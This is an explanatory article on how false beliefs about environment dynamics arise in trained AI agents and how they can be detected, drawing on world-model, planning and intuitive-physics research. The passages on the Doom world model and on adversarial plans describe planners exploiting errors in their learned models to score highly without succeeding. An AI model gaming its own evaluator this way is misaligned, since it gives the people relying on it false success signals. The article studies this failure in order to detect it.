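# Finding false beliefs about the environment in trained AI agents: human common-sense checks and automated probes

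## What is a false belief about how an environment works?

An artificial agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it, such as a warehouse robot, a chess program, or a language model that operates a computer. Developers rarely write out the agent's choices by hand. They train it, often by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things and the training process strengthens whatever led to reward. The result is usually a large neural network made up of millions of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. A trained agent can do its job well and still act on a false belief about its environment, such as that a dry floor is slippery or that a box stops existing when something hides it.

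Finding such a mistake requires a way to find out what the agent expects and something to compare that expectation with. Where the environment resembles the everyday world, the obvious comparison is with what people already know about things like floors and boxes. How well this comparison works is an empirical question, and answering it requires defining some terms first.

### Policies, dynamics and world models

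A *state* is the situation at one moment: where the robot is, which doors are open. The agent picks an action by its *policy*, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns what it has observed into a next action, and the environment then moves to a new state. The rules of that last move are the *environment dynamics*. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes them in the standard way, as a transition function:

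P(next state | state, action)

P is the probability that a given state comes next if the agent takes a given action in the current state. When a robot pushes an unlocked door, P is close to 1 for "door open" and small for "door stuck".

A *world model* is an agent's representation of those dynamics. At its core, according to the survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The survey also warns that usage varies so much between research communities that two papers on "world models" may not be comparable. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model as any approximation of the transition function with bounded error. They set aside a looser usage that covers only a representation of the current state. That usage would blur the difference between being wrong about where things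 are and being wrong about how they behave.

Some agents have an *explicit* world model, a separate component that outputs predictions. A tester can run it forward on an imagined series of actions to get a *rollout*, a sequence of predicted states. Other agents have at most an *implicit* world model, contained in the policy, which a tester can't query separately. Richens and colleagues gave a partial answer to whether such agents have a world model at all. They proved that if an agent comes close enough to the best possible success rate on a wide enough set of multi-step goals, its policy alone determines an approximation of the transition function, and the approximation improves as the goals get longer. This doesn't hold for myopic agents, which only ever have to bring about the very next state. Richens and colleagues constructed one that acts optimally whatever the transition probabilities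 are, so its behaviour carries no information about them. They also note that their proof for multi-step goals shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

A *false dynamics belief* is a part of an agent's world model that guides its actions and differs from the environment's true dynamics. "Belief" here doesn't imply conviction or experience, though deciding when a pattern inside a network counts as a belief takes some care.

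Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, found an unusually clear example of a false belief about an environment. They had thirteen copies of an AI coding assistant each control a simulated body on an island with blocks, a rock and a ring. Each was left alone there for thirty hours and could keep notes in text files. Agent 7 wrote, falsely, that the Place command cannot stack blocks reliably and that throwing them works better. It was among the weakest tower builders of the group. When the researchers erased every mention of the idea from its notes and ran it again, its towers got significantly taller, which shows that the false belief had been guiding its actions.

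An agent's belief about an action can be incomplete rather than false. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes both kinds among the starting assumptions of a language agent that does chores in a text-based household. To cool a mug, for example, the agent must be holding it and standing at the open fridge. Once the agent learned this condition, it added the missing trip to the fridge to its plan.

### A robot that avoids a tile

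Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination by crossing a smooth tile or by going around it. Crossing takes 4 steps, plus 10 more if the robot slips. The detour takes 8 steps and is safe. If the probability of slipping is p, the expected cost of crossing is

4 + 10p

The true slip probability is 0.2, so crossing takes 6 steps on average and is the better route. The robot acts as if the probability were 0.8. If that were true, crossing would take 12 steps on average, so the robot takes the detour and wastes 2 steps on average each time.

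Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, a small grid world for trying out learning algorithms, has an adjustable version of the same feature. By default, the player moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and slides to each side with probability 1/3, but a setting changes these probabilities or turns slipping off. A tester could train an agent at one slip rate, move it to another, and know exactly which expectation is now wrong. An error put into a system on purpose is called a *seeded fault*. Testers can use seeded faults to score a checking method because they know what there is to find.

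The false belief is hard to detect from the robot's average reward. If a full delivery takes 200 steps, the needless detour accounts for 1% of them, and every parcel arrives. The robot also doesn't encounter evidence against its belief. A model's *surprise* measures how improbable an observation was under that model, often as the negative logarithm of its probability. Crossing without slipping would produce 2.3 bits of surprise for this robot, compared with 0.3 bits for one with the right belief. But this robot never crosses, and the detour takes 8 steps, as it predicts.

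Some false beliefs don't affect how well an agent does. A robot that put the slip probability at 0.35 would expect the crossing to take 7.5 steps, cross anyway, and do exactly as well as a robot with a perfect model. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that such beliefs are normal in capable agents. Success tends to depend on a few bottleneck steps, such as logging in to a website, and an agent often succeeds with a completely wrong model of the parts of the environment its task doesn't involve.

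A false belief about an environment can go unnoticed until the task changes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks proposed was legal, and 97% of the routes from one network were the true shortest path. Yet the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions had streets running in impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. These errors affected the routes noticeably only when the researchers forced detours. When they replaced 1% of the turns from the network that had scored 97% with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%.

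Watching the delivery robot is only a little more informative than reading its score. The two routes are equally good when 4 + 10p = 8, or p = 0.4, so one observed detour shows only that the robot believes the slip probability is above 0.4. It would take the detour whether it believed the probability was 0.41 or 0.99. Narrowing the range requires observing choices where the trade-off is different, for instance with a longer detour.

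### Other explanations for the same detour

Even the inference to 0.4 assumes that the detour comes from a belief about slipping. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent called PlaNet, which has separate learned models for the current state, transitions and reward. PlaNet generates many possible action sequences, uses the transition model to predict where each would lead, and uses the reward model to estimate the reward for each. A false belief about dynamics is an error in the transition model. If the delivery robot had the same design, an error in either of the other two models could also send it around the tile.

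The agent might understand how wet and dry tiles behave but be wrong about the current state, mistaking this dry tile for the wet one by the entrance. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studied agents that neglect what they have just observed in this way. When the researchers corrected the agents' beliefs about the current state by hand, success rates on those cases rose markedly, which suggests that the agents could reason well enough once they had the facts.

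The agent might instead have the wrong goal. A robot whose training happened to reward carpeted routes might prefer carpet. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of an agent trained with a coin in a fixed place. When the coin is moved, the agent goes to the wrong spot but gets past the obstacles without trouble, so it seems to understand how the level works. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of the intended task in the new setting, and otherwise treats it as a capability failure. Mistaking a wrong goal for a false belief about dynamics can make a repair backfire. A better transition model helps an agent that plans badly, but as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* points out, it may make things worse if the goal is wrong, because the agent then pursues that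 goal more competently.

Finally, the robot may have no belief about the tile because it has never been near it. On the island in Cloos and colleagues' study, Agent 12 never recorded the combination of jumping and moving that gets a body onto a raised platform, and it never got onto one, either in its thirty hours or in the tests afterwards. A missing entry seems to have held it back, and deleting existing entries would not have supplied it.

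*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model can leave out and still be enough for the agent that uses it. In the paper's example, one action resets a hidden bit at random, another holds it fixed, and each observation is a noisy reading of the bit. A model that covers everything an agent could do needs infinitely many states, because an agent might hold for any length of time and its estimate of the bit would keep changing. The paper pairs this environment with a controller that never holds more than twice in a row, and a model of what that pair actually does needs only finitely many states. The smaller model leaves out a tenth consecutive hold rather than being wrong about it.

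Absent and false beliefs are harder to tell apart in neural networks, because a network outputs a number for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. If the robot detours because its transition model outputs 0.8 for a kind of tile it has never encountered, that is a false belief by the definition above. If the output never affects a choice, it is better to say that the robot has no belief about that kind of tile.

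### Checking against common sense

A *common-sense check* compares what an agent expects with what a person, or an automated judge standing in for one, finds plausible. The person draws on *intuitive theories*, the everyday and mostly untaught understanding of how objects and other agents behave. For the delivery robot, a tester might show someone the dry tile with the statement "a robot crossing here slips eight times in ten", and most people would object.

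Producing that statement may be the hard part. It could come from the agent's notes, answers or behaviour, from a plan or rollout, or from a *probe*, a small model trained to read a stated fact from a network's internal activations. A *violation of expectation* test needs no statement. It shows possible and impossible events and measures which cause more surprise. This method works for both infants and machines.

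Plausible beliefs can be false and implausible ones true, though, and the island has examples of both. Its designers made the rock produce new blocks whenever it lands hard enough. Agents discovered this and wrote it down correctly, but a sensible person reading the note would call it nonsense. The simulation contains no aerodynamics, yet one agent gave the reasonable-sounding explanation that the ring flies farther than other objects because its stable shape gives it an aerodynamic advantage. The same reader would probably have caught agent 7's false belief that blocks cannot be stacked by placing them.

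### Scoring a check

The *hit rate* of a check is the share of real errors that it flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct cases that it wrongly flags. (Medicine calls the hit rate sensitivity, and one minus the false alarm rate specificity.) Neither means much alone, since a judge who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. *Youden's J*, which dates from 1950, combines them by subtraction:

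J = hit rate − false alarm rate

Grunau and Linn (2018) explain in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* that a check with J = 1 makes no errors, one with J = 0 is useless, and one with a negative J is misleading because it flags correct cases more often than wrong ones. J treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which they often aren't.

J doesn't account for how common false beliefs are. Consider a check with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 20%, so that J is 0.4. If, for illustration, 1 in 100 of an agent's beliefs is false, then among 10,000 beliefs the check flags 60 of the 100 false ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 true ones. Only about 3% of its 2,040 flags are correct. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) does the same calculation for a much more accurate check, an imaginary detector of AI-written essays with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%.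 If 1 in 100 essays is written by AI, only 16% of the detector's flags are correct.

If the 60/20 check is run on a test set in which half the beliefs are seeded faults, it flags 60 false beliefs and 20 true ones out of every 200, so 75% of its flags are right, although the check itself has not changed. This is why Grunau and Linn argue that when researchers choose the proportion of bad cases in a study, its results cannot show what share of flags will be right in use. Hit rates and false alarm rates carry over to real use better, as long as the seeded faults resemble the ones that training produces.

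When 3% of flags are correct, a reviewer examines 34 flagged beliefs for each false one found, compared with 100 beliefs when picking at random. However, 40 of the 100 false beliefs are never flagged. Catching all 100 with the same number of false alarms would raise the share of correct flags only to about 5%. For half the flags to be correct at the original hit rate, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 20% to about 0.6%.

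## Where do false beliefs come from, and can a learned model flag its own errors?

When only 3% of a check's flags are correct, people spend a lot of time sorting through them. It would take less time if the agent's own model could flag the predictions most likely to be wrong. Whether this works depends on how the errors get into the model. Their origin is easiest to trace in an agent with an explicit world model, because a tester can look at its predictions directly.

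### Training a world model and planning with it

Training uses recordings of what an agent observed, what it did and what it observed next. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a common design with three learned parts. An encoder compresses each camera image into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent state. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A decoder turns latent states back into images. Training first adjusts the encoder and decoder until the decoded images resemble the originals. It then adjusts the dynamics model until its predictions match the latent states of the images that came next in the recordings.

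A planner can try out actions in the dynamics model instead of the environment. One widely used planner, the cross-entropy method (CEM), works by repeated guessing. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies a version that samples 300 sequences of 25 actions and uses the dynamics model to produce a rollout for each. It scores each rollout by how close the predicted final state is to the goal, keeps the best 30, and samples the next 300 sequences from around those. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of its current guesses as the plan. The plan isn't tested in the real environment until the agent carries it out.

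Developers can also train a policy inside the model, as if the model were the environment. The policy can then learn any false belief in the model.

### Gaps, wrong labels and later changes

Errors can arise without an attacker. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists incomplete data, partial observability, model bias and unsuitable objectives among their ordinary sources.

A gap in the data can produce a false belief about a single event. In *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026), an agent in a small grid world must fetch a key, open a door in a wall and reach a goal on the other side. Its model was trained on 12,000 steps of random wandering, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. The model never learned that picking up the key means carrying it. After a pickup, it predicted a value of 0.19 for "carrying", and the door stays shut for any value below 0.5. Every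 imagined route through the door therefore appeared to fail, and the agent circled on the near side without ever reaching the goal. The model's average prediction error was no worse than that of other models that succeeded 97% of the time, because pickups make up a small share of all steps. But anyone told "after you pick up the key, you are not holding it" would immediately recognize the error.

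Hansen and Wang argue that gaps like this explain most errors in world models. They trained a model on video from 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of failure:

- The encoder and decoder sometimes replaced the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from the training data. This is a mistake about the current state.
- The dynamics model sometimes ignored the action and predicted much the same future whatever the agent did.
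- Long rollouts sometimes contained impossible events, such as the ball in the video game Pong teleporting back into play after a point.

All three were more common in situations that the training data rarely covered.

More data doesn't help if the data are wrong. In the Wall task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. Tian and colleagues found an error in the task's public training data: one unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but only one unit in the stored positions. DINO-WM, a published world model, learned both rates and so underestimated by half how much an action changes the position. Its error on held-out data looked normal, presumably because the held-out data had the same fault.

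A belief can also be true when the agent forms it and become false later, as when someone changes Frozen Lake's slip setting after training. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) studied language agents that faced such changes in the middle of a task. In one test environment, the connections between places changed while the agent was navigating.

### Planning selects for errors

A planner keeps the plans its model rates highest, and a plan can rate highly because it is good or because the model is too optimistic about it. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) describe the size of this effect in a simple case. If L plans are about equally good and the model's error on each is random with spread σ, the planner picks the plan the model overrates most. The expected overestimate grows like σ√(2 log L), so searching more plans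 raises the chosen plan's predicted value without improving the plan.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reported a well-known early case. Its agent played a level of the shooter game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They trained a second network to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die. Together the two networks could stand in for the game, so the researchers evolved a small controller entirely inside this learned version and then moved it to the real one.

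In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the learned model from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. No such trick exists in the real game. The controller also received the second network's internal state as input, which made these weaknesses easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the learned game was with a setting called temperature. At the lowest temperature the monsters never fired whatever the controller did. The average scores show what this did to training:

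| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, and the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game scored slightly below that in the real one. More randomness in the learned game made the model's mistakes harder to exploit, but too much made the game too hard to learn from. Anyone who had seen the real game could have spotted the problem by watching the learned one for a minute, but scores in the learned game didn't reveal it.

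*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this failure, *model exploitation*, a formal definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies A and B that it ranks in the opposite order from reality:

value in the model: A > B

true value: B > A

The delivery robot that takes the needless detour fits the definition. The robot that put the slip probability at 0.35 ranks those two routes correctly. But if there is also a 7-step route, it will choose that over the crossing, because it expects the crossing to take 7.5 steps when it really takes 6. The more options an agent has, the more pairs an error could put in the wrong order.

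The paper proves a general version of this. Over a large enough set of policies, a model must either rank every policy in its true order, treat them all as equally good, or get at least one pair backwards. The proof shows only that a reversed pair exists, not that a planner will land on it or that the mistake will do much harm. The paper also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan safely under a relaxed definition of exploitation.

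### Which errors change decisions

If nearly every model is wrong somewhere, a checker needs to know which errors matter. Wang and colleagues propose measuring *decision-relevant prediction error* (DRPE). They describe the state as a list of numbers and give each number i a weight wᵢ, which is zero if the number has no bearing on the decision. The weights sum to 1. For each step of a rollout, they compute

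Σ wᵢ × (predicted valueᵢ − true valueᵢ)²

DRPE is the average of this sum over the steps and over many rollouts. Ordinary prediction error uses the same formula with equal weights.

Wang and colleagues describe the state of their grid world with twelve numbers. Six matter for reaching the goal: the agent's position (two numbers), the key's position (two), whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six describe distractions, such as a colour and two objects that move at random. Wang and colleagues made 48 models by adding controlled amounts of noise to perfect predictions, sometimes to the numbers that matter and sometimes to the distractions. They added seven models trained in the usual way and ran the same planner with each of the 55.

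Ordinary error predicted success poorly. Its rank correlation with success was −0.25, compared with −0.84 for DRPE. A correlation of −1 would mean that the model with less error always did better, and 0 would mean no relation. In the clearest comparison, two models had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but the one with errors on the distractions reached the goal 97% of the time, while the other reached it 37% of the time.

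Relevance depends on the task. In a second task, the colour determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. Noisy colour predictions had done no harm before, but here a model with them fell from 97% success to 82%. The error had been hidden in the same way as the false streets in the taxi networks' maps.

The design of the experiment partly guarantees its main result. The planner reads only the six relevant numbers, so noise on the other six could not have affected its plans. Among the seven trained models, neither measure reliably ranked them by performance. The model with the lowest DRPE succeeded only 4% of the time, because its rollouts drifted into situations unlike its training data. Attempts to estimate the weights from data also failed.

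Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that plan from images. They note that a planner only compares plans, so an error that makes every plan look 10 cm worse doesn't change which one it picks. They call the part of the error that can reorder plans the *decision-relevant residual*, which is what remains after the best possible shift and rescaling of the model's scores. Further training lowered prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, but when they first measured the choice of plan, it had clearly improved in only 7. Across the 18, improvement in the choice of plan had a rank correlation of 0.82 with reductions in the decision-relevant residual and 0.61 with reductions in prediction error.

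Both measures work only if the tester already knows the truth. Wang and colleagues knew what was relevant because they had built the world, and Lu and colleagues used a simulator to run 128 candidate plans for every situation and see how each one ended.

### Self-checks on recordings and on plans

Some signals of a model's errors can be computed without knowing what really happened. Hansen and Wang tested three. The first measures how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second measures how much a prediction keeps shifting while the model refines it. The third measures the spread when the model generates the same prediction several times from different random starting noise. On 9,000 held-out recordings, all three tended to be higher where the rollout was further from what really happened. Hansen and Wang also used the signals to decide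 where to collect more data, and adapted their model to unfamiliar environments with as few as 50 real trajectories. *MEND* (2026) describes a related detector that picks out suspicious regions of a predicted image so the system can correct them or save them for retraining. Measuring surprise, by contrast, requires a real observation to compare with the prediction, so it can't reveal errors in a plan the agent has not yet carried out.

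However, the 9,000 recordings did not cover the harder case of futures that a planner has selected for looking good. Tian and colleagues tested that case by running CEM on 148 Wall problems and carrying out its current plan in the simulator after every round. The model's predicted distance to the goal kept falling throughout the search, but the share of plans that worked peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and, with a longer search, to 28% after 60. CEM found a working plan for 122 of the problems at some point in the 30 rounds, but its final plan failed on 64 of those (52%).

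Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts success and the plan fails. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised so that a network gives a wrong output. The researchers tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of these, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The highest share came from the MPPI planner on the Wall task. In the other six combinations, the share was at most 8%.

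They then asked whether any score could separate the adversarial plans from those that still worked. They measured this by the *AUC*, the area under the curve of hit rate against false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial plan gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen working one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model's own predicted distance to the goal had an AUC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. The best of several scores for detecting unfamiliar predictions reached 0.63, and scores based on how extreme the planned actions were also reached at most 0.63.

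These scores probably fail because the search has already pushed the predicted future towards looking like success, whether or not the plan works. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real image is. A person who saw only that ending would probably not object either, which also limits what people can learn from inspecting an agent's search tree.

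### Reading the actions back from the plan

A tester can also compare a plan's actions with its predicted states. Tian and colleagues trained a small *inverse-dynamics network* on recorded states and actions to infer which action came between two consecutive states. They then applied it to the states that the world model predicted for each candidate plan. If a plan calls for a push of 10 but the predicted states look like the result of a push of 5, the mismatch counts against the plan, and CEM becomes less likely to keep it. Tian and colleagues call this the *round-trip check* because it goes from actions to predicted states and back to actions.

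The world models in this study predict one state for every five actions. Many sets of five actions lead to the same place, so the individual actions can't be determined from the states before and after. A network trained to recover them did no better than guessing the average. The check therefore recovers only the sum of the five actions.

The check increased planning time by 0.2% to 3.1%. It raised the success rate of CEM's final plan from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube. With MPPI and another world model, success on Wall rose from 56% to 94%. Stopping the search at its best round would have given CEM a 56% success rate on Wall, and penalising plans on which five versions of the model disagreed gave 61%.

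The gains were much smaller in some settings. On Wall, when the agent could replan under a standard protocol that stops each search after 10 rounds, success was 88% without the check and 89% with it. On a task with a jointed arm, where actions don't simply add up, the check raised success only from 37% to 41%. It could also hurt planners that rarely produced adversarial plans, in the worst case lowering success from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues therefore suggest first running the planner on about 50 problems, executing the plan after every round, and adding the check only if many problems solved in one round fail in a later one. This test requires a simulator or a real environment where failure is acceptable.

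The round-trip check also doesn't identify the false belief, because it only has to rank bad plans below good ones for the same problem. The researchers themselves found the wrong positions in the Wall data by tracing the failures. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success to 82–85% without the check.

### When several models share a mistake

Another common self-check is to train several versions of a model and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This can only work if the versions make different mistakes.

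*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) tests a driving agent in the CARLA simulator. When the agent looks at the road, its latent state takes in the current camera image (a *posterior* state). When it plans, it imagines future states without new images (*prior* states). A probe trained to detect an obstacle ahead from the latent state had an AUC of 0.85 on posterior states, 0.79 after one imagined step and 0.71 after fifteen. The obstacle gradually faded from the agent's imagined future although nothing had moved it, which looks a lot like a belief that things disappear when nobody is watching them.

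The agent had five prediction heads, separately trained outputs that each predict the next state. Disagreement between them was barely better than chance at distinguishing imagined drives with an obstacle from those without one (AUC 0.52). The obstacle disappeared from the heads' predictions in the same way, so their disagreement gave the planner no warning. The agent drove a route with three obstacles three times and avoided none of them in nine encounters. When the researchers gave it the obstacles' coordinates and several hand-written rules for evading them, it avoided all 28 it met across three routes.

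The study tested one trained model on a few fixed routes. The probe was trained only on posterior states, so some of its decline may occur because imagined states differ from those, though that mismatch wouldn't obviously get worse with every step. The 0.52 figure also measures whether disagreement detects obstacles, which is not quite the same as detecting that the model has lost track of an obstacle.

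Lu and colleagues measured how much of their models' decision-relevant error was shared. Averaging M models shrinks the errors particular to each model by a factor of about √M but leaves the shared error unchanged. Among models that differed only in their random starting conditions for training, 0% to 28% of the error was independent. Combining three of them still raised success from 89.6% to 92.0% on PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a block into place. Models from different training recipes shared less of their error. A false belief that comes from the training data, such as the halved distances in Wall, is likely to be in every version, and then their predictions will agree even though they are wrong.

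### Checking beliefs by acting

An agent can also get evidence from outside its model by taking time to run tests in the environment. Song and Cai built EnvProbe, a method for language agents that keep a list of beliefs, such as whether a tool is available or a door is locked. At each step the agent can either act or look up the true value of one belief. EnvProbe picks the belief to check by adding up four scores and taking the highest total: the belief's importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, the time since it was last checked and the agent's stated uncertainty about it.

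The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. On tasks where some tools depend on others, 43.1% of the agents' beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% when they checked beliefs on a fixed schedule. On tasks about places and objects, the figures were 34.1% and 30.3%.

Checking took steps away from the task. When Song and Cai removed stated uncertainty from the total, the share of correct beliefs on the tool tasks rose to 48.8%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. An agent that relies on uncertainty alone, however, never checks the false beliefs it is confident about. If it is confident in 60% of its false beliefs, it can find at most 40% of them this way.

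Other results in the paper make the benefit less certain. In one comparison, agents that never checked anything scored higher than EnvProbe on the tasks about places and objects (38.7% versus 34.1%). On the tool tasks, no checks were recorded as correcting a false belief, which Song and Cai attribute to limitations in the scoring.

EnvProbe's task is also easier than that of an agent testing its beliefs about dynamics. Most of EnvProbe's beliefs concern the current state, which a single look-up reveals. The delivery robot would have to test its belief by crossing the tile, which it expects to take 4 more steps than the detour. One crossing without a slip is four times as likely if the slip probability is 0.2 as if it is 0.8. If the robot initially believed 0.8 was nine times as likely as 0.2, it would need two crossings without a slip to favor 0.2.

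### Simulating a single guess

Running a simulation before acting can entrench a false belief. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine AI models, none newer than GPT-5, the option of simulating an action before taking it. For the interactive tasks, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct. Most models still did worse on average with access to it. The exceptions were GPT-5, which went from 47% to 48%, and GPT-5-mini, which went from 41% to 43%. Requiring the models to simulate before every action lowered performance further. Models that ran more simulations also tended to fail more often, though harder problems may have prompted more simulations.

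For questions about images, the simulator was a video generator that produced whatever scene the model described. The models mostly used it to confirm an existing guess. This helped when the video exposed an implausible guess. When the guess was wrong but plausible, the generator could produce a convincing scene that matched it, which reinforced the error. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several competing guesses and choosing the one that best fits what the agent has observed, but they did not test this.

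If an agent uses its own world model as the simulator, the simulation also contains the false belief. If the delivery robot simulated the crossing to check whether the tile was slippery, the simulated robot would slip in eight runs out of ten. Simulating competing guesses wouldn't show which was right either, because the robot has no observations of the tile to compare them with.

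## Which violations of everyday physics do people notice?

People have a model of the environment that is independent of the agent's. Without studying physics, they expect a ball that rolls behind a sofa to still exist and a cup pushed off a table to fall. In *Judgments of effort for magical violations of intuitive physics*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) compare the intuitive theories behind such expectations to scientific theories. Both consist of concepts and rules for how the concepts interact, and people use both to predict and explain. Intuitive physics covers everyday objects, and intuitive psychology covers people and other agents.

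Four principles of intuitive physics come up repeatedly in experiments:

- *Permanence*: objects don't appear or disappear for no reason.
- *Continuity*: objects move along connected paths and don't jump from place to place.
- *Solidity*: two objects can't occupy the same space at the same time.
- *Support*: objects fall if nothing holds them up.

Violation-of-expectation experiments, which began in the 1980s, provide evidence that infants already expect hidden objects to persist, moving objects to follow connected paths and unsupported objects to fall (Perez and Feigenson, 2022).

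### What infants' looking times show

Infants can't say what they expect, so researchers time how long they look. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on support, in which infants watch a ball roll along a platform until they get used to the scene and look away sooner. They then see two new endings. In one, the ball rolls across a new platform that holds it up. In the other, it takes the same path, but the platform is too short and the ball hangs in the air. The two endings look about equally new, so if infants look longer at the hovering ball, the researchers infer that the infants expected it to fall.

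Kunin and colleagues pooled 76 studies of this kind, some about objects and others about agents, with 1,899 infants between 3 and 12 months old. On average, infants looked at the unexpected event 2.1 seconds (about 25%) longer, and 62 of the 76 studies found a difference in that direction. The difference was 0.29 standard deviations. If looking times followed a bell curve, a random look at an unexpected event would outlast a random look at an expected one only about 58% of the time. The method can therefore show what a group of infants expects, but one infant's reaction to one event is weak evidence. The true effect may be smaller, because studies that found no difference may have gone unpublished. Tests for this gave mixed results, and the larger of two corrections reduced the effect to 0.17 standard deviations.

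Critics doubt that longer looking reflects a broken expectation. Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, argues that the scenes contain too many features for researchers to control, so infants may be reacting to something else. For example, in one well-known study of whether infants understand other people's mistakes, a toy slice of watermelon moves from one box to another by itself. The study's interpretation depends on infants not being preoccupied with this movement. Paulus concludes that infant psychology should give up the method. *How we know what babies know* raises a different objection, that recording only total looking time discards most of the information about how infants explore a scene.

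Defenders such as Stahl and Kibbe (2022) reply that different ways of measuring infants' reactions give consistent results. Kunin and colleagues found further evidence against a purely visual explanation. Infants who got used to the original scene faster looked longer at an ordinary ending that was visually new, but their speed didn't predict how much longer they looked at an unexpected one. If both reactions were responses to visual novelty, the infants' speed should have predicted both. This suggests the reactions have different causes, though it doesn't prove that infants hold a principle such as solidity.

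The dispute matters less for common-sense checks on AI agents, because adults would do the checking and can say what they find odd.

### How surprising, when and why

In *The fine structure of surprise in intuitive physics*, Smith, Mei and colleagues (2020) showed adults animated scenes based on the infant experiments. Each of the eight scenarios had a violation and one or more controls with similar motion but nothing impossible. Each scenario came in eight versions with different objects, which made 64 templates, and every participant saw one video from each.

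The researchers gave three groups different tasks. Sixty people rated how surprising each video was on a scale from 0 to 100. Another sixty pressed a key whenever something surprising happened. The remaining 95 chose what had happened from a list that included "an object disappeared" and "an object teleported", and could choose more than one option.

Compared with the controls, the violation in all 64 templates got a higher average rating, more people pressed the key, and more people chose a surprising event from the list. The three measures also ranked the videos similarly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.96. Part of that agreement comes from the large gap between violations and controls, and the correlations among the violations alone were 0.61 to 0.82. These are group results, so they don't show a single person's hit rate or false alarm rate.

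Participants agreed less on what had gone wrong:

| Scenario | What the violation video showed | Most common explanation | Share choosing exactly this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | An extra object appears from behind a screen | Object appeared | 87% |
| Vanish | An object disappears behind a screen | Object disappeared | 83% |
| Discontinuous (invisible) | An object emerges from one screen and goes back, then one emerges from a separate screen; at the end there is only one object | Object teleported | 71% |
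| Overturn (short) | A screen rotates through the place where an object stands | Object disappeared | 60% |
| Block | An object ends up on the far side of a wall | Object passed through another | 57% |
| Delay | An object goes behind one side of a wide screen and comes out at the other side too soon | Object teleported | 53% |
| Discontinuous (visible) | An object moves between two screens in full view; at the end there are two objects | Object appeared | 52% |
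| Overturn (long) | A screen rotates through an object, then rotates back and reveals it again | Object passed through another | 28% |

The most common explanation accounts for an average of 61% of answers across the eight scenarios. In the long Overturn scenario, 25% of people said the object had disappeared, nearly as many as said the screen had passed through it.

People were most surprised when objects came into or went out of existence. Delay surprised them least, although the object could only have got across in time by teleporting or by speeding up and slowing down enormously. To notice the problem in Delay, people have to estimate roughly how long the trip should take, whereas in Vanish they only have to remember that there was an object.

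People's explanations also tended to place the cause of their surprise at a different moment from the surprise itself. In the invisible version of Discontinuous, 69% of the key-press responses fell into a group that came only at the very end, when the screens dropped and one object was missing. That timing makes sense if people had assumed all along that there were two objects. But the most common explanation was that a single object had teleported, which would have happened earlier, when it emerged from the second screen. Only 15% of the responses had that earlier timing. Delay showed a similar mismatch.

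In the long Overturn scenario, people noted more than one surprise in 56% of cases when pressing a key, compared with 23% when choosing explanations. Smith and colleagues suggest that people look back over a scene and settle on a simpler account than their moment-by-moment reactions imply. Different people did the two tasks, so the experiment doesn't show anyone changing their mind.
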